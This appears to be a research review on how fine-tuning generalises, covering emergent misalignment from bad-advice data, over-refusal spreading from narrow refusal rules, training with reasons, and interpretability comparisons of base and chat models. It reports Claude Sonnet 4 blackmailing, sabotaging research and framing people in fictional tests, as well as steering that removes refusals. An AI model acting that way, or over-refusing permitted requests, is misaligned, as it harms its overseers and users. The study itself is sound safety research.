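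Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied this effect with three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education, using 5,900 training examples from each. Most of their experiments used OLMo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning.

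The researchers asked the trained models 44 questions, ten times each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Such answers were very rare before training but made up about 45% of the total after training on wrong career advice. The rate was higher for questions about safety and harm, which more often ask for advice, than for questions about the model's persona and worldview, which are least like the training data.

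Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, produced a slightly higher rate of misaligned answers than training on the full set, although 1% had little effect unless the researchers repeated the examples. Paulo and colleagues used an approximation called an influence function to estimate how much each example contributed to the misaligned answers. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples differed between model families and sizes, so a developer can't assume that a training set tested on one model will have the same side effects on another.

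One explanation is that the general lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one. Suppose a model's score for giving a bad answer is $3u$ for any request for advice, plus $v$ if the request is about careers. The weights $u$ and $v$ start at 0, and training on career advice raises the score to 5. Gradient descent changes $u$ three times as fast as $v$, so it reaches $u = 1.5$ and $v = 0.5$. The score for medical advice is then 4.5, even though medical advice never appeared in training. The narrow solution, $u = 0$ and $v = 5$, fits the career examples equally well but requires changing the weights about three times as much.

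Paulo and colleagues describe a related explanation in which training reinforces a harmful persona the model already represents. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who kept the learning narrow by adding a KL penalty. In the example, a penalty for changing the medical answers would suppress $u$ and force training to use $v$. However, Kaczér and colleagues compared several such methods and found none that preserved the narrow behaviour perfectly and also prevented the wider misalignment.

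Wrong-advice training is clearly a limited guide to refusal training. Wrong advice on careers and wrong advice on cars both suggest a speaker who means harm, while refusing the tenant suggests at most a cautious one. If that caution spread, the model would over-refuse, which the questions Paulo and colleagues used weren't designed to measure. The wrong-advice datasets also contain no counterexamples, whereas a developer who trains a model to refuse B can include A and C as counterexamples.

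If refusing legal advice raises a weight shared by all requests for advice, the model may begin to refuse questions about careers or study plans that the policy allows. Training on allowed requests from those fields would limit this spread, as the penalty on medical answers does. A developer whose rule covers law, medicine and finance wants some of that spread, and would need to include both allowed and disallowed requests near the rule's limits.

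Another way to contain the spread is to leave the main model's weights unchanged. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues did this in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of six harm types, including profanity, social bias and violence. Another adapter, the router, classifies the model's draft response and selects the adapter that will rewrite it. The router achieved F1 scores above 0.80 on three datasets.

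An adapter for unqualified advice could turn a definitive recommendation into general information, without affecting recipes as long as the router didn't select it. But the router would have to detect when the rule applies. Campbell and colleagues took their labels from an existing safety classifier, Granite Guardian. A router trained on labels that don't account for who is asking would treat the same draft answer alike for B and C.

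### Cases, reasons and written rules

The explanation given with a training example affects what a model learns from it. Paulo and colleagues mention an earlier finding that training on insecure code didn't cause emergent misalignment when the data said the code was for educational purposes. If an explanation can limit how broadly a model generalizes from bad examples, it might also help a model learn the intended rule from refusals.

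Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on a different problem. In fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to achieve a goal. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

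They then generated responses by also instructing the model to think about ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed these instructions before training. As before, the assistant acted acceptably in these examples, but it explained why more often. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Restricting every dataset to 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the difference wasn't due to the number of examples.

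A less similar dataset achieved the same improvement with about 3 million tokens as the scenarios did with 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In this dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Most of the benefit came from the last stage of preparation, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that stage, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, close to where it had started, so the quality of the reasoning in the responses seems to have mattered most.

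Kim and Kim found something similar in their much smaller experiment. A specific reason, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal, led to fewer false refusals than a generic one about "this kind of behavior". For request B, a specific reason might be that the decision to appeal depends on the tenant's papers and that no lawyer will check the answer, which are the two facts the rule depends on. "I can't provide legal advice" includes only the topic, and a model could learn from it to refuse A and C as well. Neither study tested such reasons for professional advice.

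There is still a good argument for training directly on cases. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for some narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak. They objected to it for blackmail because they saw blackmail as a symptom of a wider failure that training on similar scenarios could hide. A developer's rule about unqualified advice is much narrower. If A, B, C and D cover most of what users ask, a model that has learned only those patterns may be good enough.

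The reasons behind such a rule also help a model less than the reasons against blackmail do. A model can infer from general ethics that it shouldn't threaten an engineer, and its pretraining data includes plenty about blackmail. It can't infer the details of one company's policy, such as that a rule covers tools offered to others but not private use, or that a supervising lawyer makes an answer acceptable, so it has to be taught them.

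Documents may be a better source for such facts than conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, written to resemble pretraining text, and compared them with models trained on the same content as questions and answers. The models trained on documents recalled facts better and fabricated less, though their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Training on a large set of such documents, together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the documents weren't about blackmail.

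The experiments give some evidence that models don't just memorise a policy and ignore it. Among models trained on different mixtures of documents, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on open-ended questions and the blackmail test. But the mixtures differed in size and content, so recall may not have been the cause. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that they hadn't fully connected the description to their own behaviour.

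*Model Spec Midtraining*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, describes a related method. It starts from a document that explains how an assistant should behave and why, generates varied texts that discuss the document, and trains a model on them. The models released with the paper learned toy values, so they don't show whether the method can teach a rule that depends on a user's circumstances.

A developer could compare these approaches for unqualified advice by training four copies of a base model on the same legal versions of A, B, C and D. The first copy would learn from short refusals and answers, the second from responses with generic reasons, and the third from responses that mention tailoring and the professional's role. The fourth would train on documents that explain the policy, then on the short responses. The most informative test would use medical requests, with no medical cases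 in the training data. If a copy refused a patient's request for a change of dose but answered the same request from the patient's doctor, it would have learned a distinction that applies beyond evictions.

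## Comparing models before and after training

Even a model that learns the rule from legal cases and applies it correctly to medical ones may have already represented the distinction before fine-tuning. To find out, researchers have to compare the base and trained models' activations on the same prompts.

### What each explanation predicts

The earlier model with three weights shows why refusal rates aren't enough to answer this question. Its weights were $b$ for the general tendency to refuse, $g$ for how strongly the model represents a professional's involvement, and $w$ for how much refusal depends on that representation. Suppose training raises $b$ from −3 to 3 and the product of $w$ and $g$ to 6. Training could produce these values from three starting points.

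| What training did | $g$ before | $w$ before | $g$ after | $w$ after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplified a weak concept | 0.05 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Connected a concept to refusal | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 6 |
| Created a concept | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In every row, the model refuses both the tenant's request B and the lawyer's request C about 5% of the time before training. After training, it refuses B 95% of the time and C 5%. Probing only the trained model also isn't enough to distinguish amplification from creation, since both end with the same weights.

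Researchers can test whether the base model already separates B from A, C and D. They can also take a direction from either the base or the trained model and use it in the other, or look for features in the trained model that the base model lacks.

| Comparison | Amplify | Connect | Create |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model separates B from A, C and D | Weakly | Clearly | No better than chance |
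| Trained model's policy direction, used in the base model | Separates B weakly, and adding it causes some refusals | Separates B, but adding it changes only judgments about the rule | Doesn't separate B |
| Base model's policy direction, used in the trained model | Works, if there was enough data to find it | Works, and now causes refusals | There is no direction to find |
| Features for B that the base model lacks | None | None | At least one |

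Real training may do all three at once, and a small test can't distinguish a weak concept from an absent one. Researchers have run versions of all three comparisons, but they used harmful requests in general rather than matched requests for professional advice.

### Base models that already refuse

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, though researchers used to assume that models learn to refuse only after pretraining. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 100 harmful instructions. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

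These rates depend heavily on the prompt. The researchers formatted each request as a conversation and labelled the reply as the assistant's, and a base model continues such a text with whatever an assistant would plausibly write. According to a comment on the post, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in this format. It refused all of them once the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, though often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Another commenter suggested that a base model would write less scrupulous replies if they were labelled as a "henchman's".

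Pretraining data may also contain refusals written by chatbots. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, and commenters pointed out that Qwen's developers had included synthetic text and instruction data in pretraining the next version. LLaMA 1's data predates ChatGPT, but its base version still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version.

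Newer base models vary even more. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, of 200 harmful requests, a Qwen base model refused 97.5%, a LLaMA one 47.5% and a Ministral one 29.5%. A developer therefore can't assume that a base model wasn't trained on safety data, and should test the particular base model before concluding that fine-tuning taught it to refuse.

### Moving a refusal direction between models

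Kissane and colleagues tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way. They calculated a refusal direction from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and the chat model's direction worked as well as the base model's own. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had mostly strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in these two models.

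In LLaMA 1, by contrast, removing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing, and removing the base model's direction didn't stop the chat version from refusing either. Chat training seems to have given this model new ways to refuse.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, partly using the same Qwen and Gemma models. They calculated directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the trained versions. They then tested each base model's direction in its trained version. The table shows the percentage of 100 requests refused.

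| Trained model | Harmless, no steering | Own direction added | Base direction added | Harmful, no steering | Own direction removed | Base direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1 | 100 | 85 | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3 | 68 | 27 | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2 | 75 | 9 | 98 | 0 | 87 |

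The base direction usually transferred badly, with two exceptions. Removing it from Qwen's chat version worked almost as well as removing the chat version's own direction, which fits Kissane and colleagues' account of that model. Adding it to the Llama version with only supervised fine-tuning produced an 85% refusal rate, perhaps because that version is easily pushed into refusing, as Du and colleagues suggest.

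Llama's base direction may also have been a poor one. Removing it from the base model lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, so we can't learn much from its failure in another model.

But training didn't disrupt every direction. Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with a direction that separates true statements from false ones. On statements about cities, the base model's truth direction changed the answers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct slightly more than that model's own direction did (0.90 against 0.88, where 1 is a complete reversal). So the change in the refusal direction isn't just a side effect of fine-tuning changing every direction.

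One study mostly moved directions from chat to base models, and the other mostly from base to chat. An invented example shows why the results can differ. Suppose a base model refuses when the first of two numbers exceeds 1, and its refusal direction is (2, 0). After training, the model refuses when the two numbers add up to more than 5, and its direction is (2, 6), which is the old direction plus a larger new component, (0, 6). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.32. A harmless request is at (0, 0). Adding the trained model's direction in the base model brings the first number to 2, so the base model refuses. Adding the base model's direction in the trained model brings the sum only to 2, so the trained model answers.

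The example explains the results for adding a direction better than those for removing one. Removing the trained model's direction would move a harmful request from (2, 0) only to (1.8, −0.6), so the base model would still refuse. Removal worked in Gemma and Qwen, which suggests that their base and chat directions overlap more than the two in the example.

Part of what training adds may be trivial. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found almost no refusal effect in the base version of OLMo 2 1B but a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning, and traces part of that direction to training on refusals that repeatedly open with the same words. Training may also change the model more deeply. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares pretrained and instruction-tuned models after pruning their weights,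 and concludes that alignment training "restructures the internal encoding of harmfulness" as well as teaching refusal.

For professional advice, moving a direction from the trained model to the base model could easily mislead. Joad and colleagues' advice direction made Gemma refuse everything, and a direction like that could make a base model refuse even if it had no concept of unqualified advice. A safer first step would be to score the base model's activations for A, B, C and D along the trained model's direction, without adding anything to them. If B scores higher than the other three, the base model already represents some of the distinction.

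### One set of features for two models

A direction has to come from prompts that researchers choose in advance. A crosscoder can find differences that nobody thought to look for. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, usually a base model and its chat version. For each token of a text $x$, it produces one list of feature strengths $f_j(x)$ and uses it to reconstruct both models' activations:

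$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

(The full formulas also include constant offsets.) Each feature has a separate direction in each model. If a feature matters only in the chat model, its base direction $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to almost nothing, so researchers compare the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

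A value of 0.5 means the feature has the same length in both models, and a value of 1 means it has no length in the base model. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, found a distinct group of features near 1, which looked like concepts that chat training had created.

Many of them weren't new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the error to the training objective. To keep few features active, the early version added a penalty, called an L1 penalty, that grows with each feature's strength and the lengths of its two directions. This can erase a direction that the base model really uses. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activations. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of length, training minimises

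$$(c - \ell)^2 + \lambda\,\ell$$

and the best length $\ell$ is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Let $\lambda$ be 2. A feature that contributes 1 in the base model and 4 in the chat model gets lengths of 0 and 3. The crosscoder gives it a $\Delta$ of 1, as if chat training had created it, when training only made it four times stronger.

The penalty also allows a shared concept to split into two features. If a concept has length 1 in both models, the penalty is 2 whether the crosscoder learns one shared feature or separate features for the base and chat models, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in the crosscoder they trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

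Their solution, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on length and instead keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of texts. Nothing pushes the shorter direction to zero, and splitting a concept takes up a place that another feature could use. They also measured how well each supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 new features failed this check, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

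Minder and colleagues then added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the early tokens of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while adding the other half closed 6%. The features identified as most specific to the chat model therefore affect its behaviour.

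Several features respond to different reasons for refusing. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to a user who expresses dislike of French people, but not at all to a question about building a bomb. Others respond to false claims by the user, missing information, and questions beyond what the model can know. The last two come closest to unqualified advice, since a request like B may omit facts that a lawyer would need. However, none of the features the paper describes concerns the absence of a qualified professional.

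About 40% of the features specific to the chat model are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Zhao and colleagues located refusal at the same markers, so these features could well matter for refusal. But a base model has little reason to learn what the markers mean, so a feature active on them may seem new only because the base model wasn't trained on the chat format.

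The corrected method still can't reliably distinguish a new feature from an existing one that training has greatly strengthened. In the example with lengths of 1 and 4, $\Delta$ is 0.875, just under the 0.9 that Minder and colleagues require of a feature specific to the chat model. If the base model's length were 0.1, $\Delta$ would be 0.99, and the feature would count as new even though training had only made it 40 times stronger. A weak concept of unqualified advice could be mistaken for a new one in the same way. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they also can't separate new features from old ones that have become active on different inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences between models can come from how researchers train the dictionary.

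One feature found with a related method does resemble a policy boundary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and describes a feature, present only in GPT-OSS, that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Reducing the feature stopped these refusals, and increasing it made the model treat harmless questions as requests for copyrighted material. Models can evidently have a specific feature for rule-based refusals. But the two models come from different developers, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-OSS acquired the feature during pretraining or afterwards.

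### Narrow fine-tuning on medical and financial advice

A rule about professional advice would probably change far less in a model than chat training does, and ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes. They learn whatever best reconstructs the activations overall, and a feature that is rarely active contributes little to that. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and added a term to the training objective:

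$$L_\Delta = \left\|(b - a) - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{start}})\,z_\Delta\right\|^2$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are activations from the starting and fine-tuned models, $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the reserved features, and each $W$ contains one model's directions for them. The crosscoder now has to predict how the activations changed, so it can't leave out small changes. The researchers also ran both models on responses that each had generated, to make the change easier to detect.

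For each of ten narrowly fine-tuned models, the method found at least one feature that changed the trained behaviour when used for steering. The best of three older versions found such a feature for six. When the method compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no feature stood out, so it doesn't seem to report differences that don't exist.

Some of the models had learned to give bad medical advice or risky financial advice. The crosscoder found two relevant features in these models. One increased harmful answers, even in the starting model, which Kassem and colleagues interpret as a capability that was present but inactive. Increasing the other feature made both models refuse even harmless questions, and decreasing it made them answer harmful ones.

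The first feature wasn't specific to the subject the model was trained on. In the model trained on bad medical advice, increasing the feature often produced risky financial suggestions or other harmful ones instead of medical advice. This fits the idea that narrow training strengthens a general tendency. This comparison is the only one here that involves medical or financial advice, but its models learned to give bad advice rather than to leave it to a professional. The starting models were chat models that already refused, so the refusal feature can't show how refusal first develops.

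Steering the starting model with a feature gives only limited evidence that the model already had the concept. Another of the ten models had learned false facts about baking, such as that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The starting model correctly rejected this claim, but agreed with it when the researchers added the feature. The starting model presumably didn't already hold the false belief in an inactive form, so the direction may have added enough of the new content to change the answer. A direction for unqualified advice could do the same.

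In another case, a model had learned to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers. Adding the direction for this preference to the starting model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs, dolphins and elephants. The same direction had a narrower effect in the trained model. A developer might see something similar if a direction made the starting model cautious about anything legal but made the trained model refuse only requests like B.

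### A dictionary from before the training

Researchers can apply an existing sparse autoencoder for the starting model, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one instead of training a crosscoder. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) did this with separate copies of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, do school maths, judge whether one sentence follows from another, or call software tools.

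Safety training hardly changed the direction of the activations at layer 22, which had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals. The feature strengths changed more, with a similarity of only 0.71. This can happen because a feature is active only above a threshold, so a small change in the activations can switch it on or off.

Chopra then found the main directions in which the activations had moved, shifted the original activations along them, and recorded which features switched. Safety training was the only task that affected more features in an early layer (30 at layer 7) than in a late one (10 at layer 22). Chopra suggests that safety training may change earlier layers than other training does.

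The evidence for this is thin. Chopra listed the ten most affected features for each direction with an unusually large effect. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the lists necessarily contained 30 and 10 features. For safety training too, the feature strengths changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7, where their similarity was still 0.90. The model that labelled the features linked only two of the 30 at layer 7 to safety. The "base" model had also been instruction-tuned and could already refuse before the experiment began.

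A more basic limitation is that a fixed dictionary has no single feature for a concept that training created. Suppose it has two features, legal topic at (1, 0, 0) and tailoring at (0, 1, 0), and training adds unqualified advice at (0, 0, 1). Both features are zero in the third coordinate, so the new concept ends up in the reconstruction error. If training had placed the concept at (1, 1, 0) instead, the dictionary would represent it as legal topic plus tailoring.

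*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a method that changes the data and the model separately, so that researchers can see which changes in a feature come from the new text and which come from the new weights. They first continue training the autoencoder on the base model with the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data.

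### When old parts make a new concept

Even a feature that passes all these checks could be a combination of things the base model already represented. A feature for unqualified advice might just combine features for legal topics, personal circumstances and the absence of a professional. On this view, fine-tuning only combines existing concepts.

The objection applies to any direction unless the number of parts is limited. Activations in Gemma 3 1B have 1,152 numbers, and Chopra's largest dictionary has 262,144 features, so some combination of features will almost certainly reproduce any direction, including one that training created. The objection is informative only if a few recognisable parts are enough to reproduce the direction and the base model represents each of them on the same prompts.

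Fine-tuning has to create any part that the base model lacks. If the base model has all the parts, their sum already separates B from the other requests, so it would be misleading to say that fine-tuning creates this distinction when it connects the sum to refusal. A model that starts with all the parts but gains a separate feature that is active only when they occur together is an intermediate case.

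The four kinds of legal request provide a test for such a feature. Let $h_A$ be the average activation for requests like A, and so on for the others. Then

$$I = (h_B - h_A) - (h_C - h_D)$$

compares the effect of tailoring without a professional to its effect with one. Suppose the first number in each activation represents tailoring and the second a professional's involvement, with a third not yet in use. In the base model, A is (0, 0, 0), B is (1, 0, 0), C is (1, 1, 0) and D is (0, 1, 0), so $I$ is (0, 0, 0). If training moves B to (1, 0, 2), $I$ becomes (0, 0, 2). The model now does something for B that the separate effects of tailoring and a professional don't account for.

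Refusal itself can produce this result, because a well-trained model refuses only B. Researchers should therefore measure $I$ at the end of the user's message, before most of the refusal signal forms, and check whether any of it remains after they remove the refusal direction. If none does, training probably connected existing parts to refusal. If some does, researchers can reasonably say that training created a modest concept from existing parts.

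What the feature is built from affects how well the rule generalises. A feature built from a general representation of tailoring should work for medical requests as well as legal ones, and it should weaken when researchers remove the base model's tailoring direction from the trained model. A feature that relied on legal wording would probably do neither.

### Safety data in pretraining

If a base model lacks a necessary part, a developer could try to supply it before fine-tuning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They rewrote harmful text to explain why it was harmful and turned the worst of it into requests followed by refusals. Some models also learned from text in which a special tag marked harmful passages. These changes began at the start of pretraining,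 20% of the way through or 60% of the way through. Other models saw only safe text throughout.

Linear probes on the final layer separated safe from unsafe web text better when the changes began earlier. The improvement was slight without the tags and much clearer with them. Models for which the changes began earlier also saw more safety data, so timing may not explain all of the improvement.

Better separation didn't always make the models safer. Under ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that started after 20% or 60%, although an earlier start gave better separation. The start-from-zero models did best with a method that discarded drafts likely to continue with the tag. The clearer representation seems to have helped most when something connected it to the output. The base models that saw only safe text were the least safe, perhaps because they had little chance to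 learn what to avoid.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found another reason not to remove all the bad examples. They trained versions of OLMo 1B on the same amount of clean web text, plus posts from the forum 4chan making up 0% to 25% of the total. They trained probes to detect toxic language from the models' attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Probes on the model with the most 4chan text were on average about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the model with none, and more of them reached high accuracy.

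The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, but steering also became more effective, up to a certain share. The same researchers had found in tiny artificial models that a feature with few training examples shares its direction with unrelated features, and that more examples reduce the overlap. By analogy, filtering amateur legal advice out of pretraining might make it harder for a model to recognise such advice later.

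Toxic posts have a distinctive vocabulary, however, and more forum advice might teach a model only more about advice. Tagging passages in which someone gives tailored legal or medical advice without a professional could help more. Whether a professional is involved hardly affects the next word in ordinary text, but it would determine the tag. Forum posts don't always show whether a professional was involved, so a developer would have to tag text that does, or synthetic pairs that differ only in that fact.
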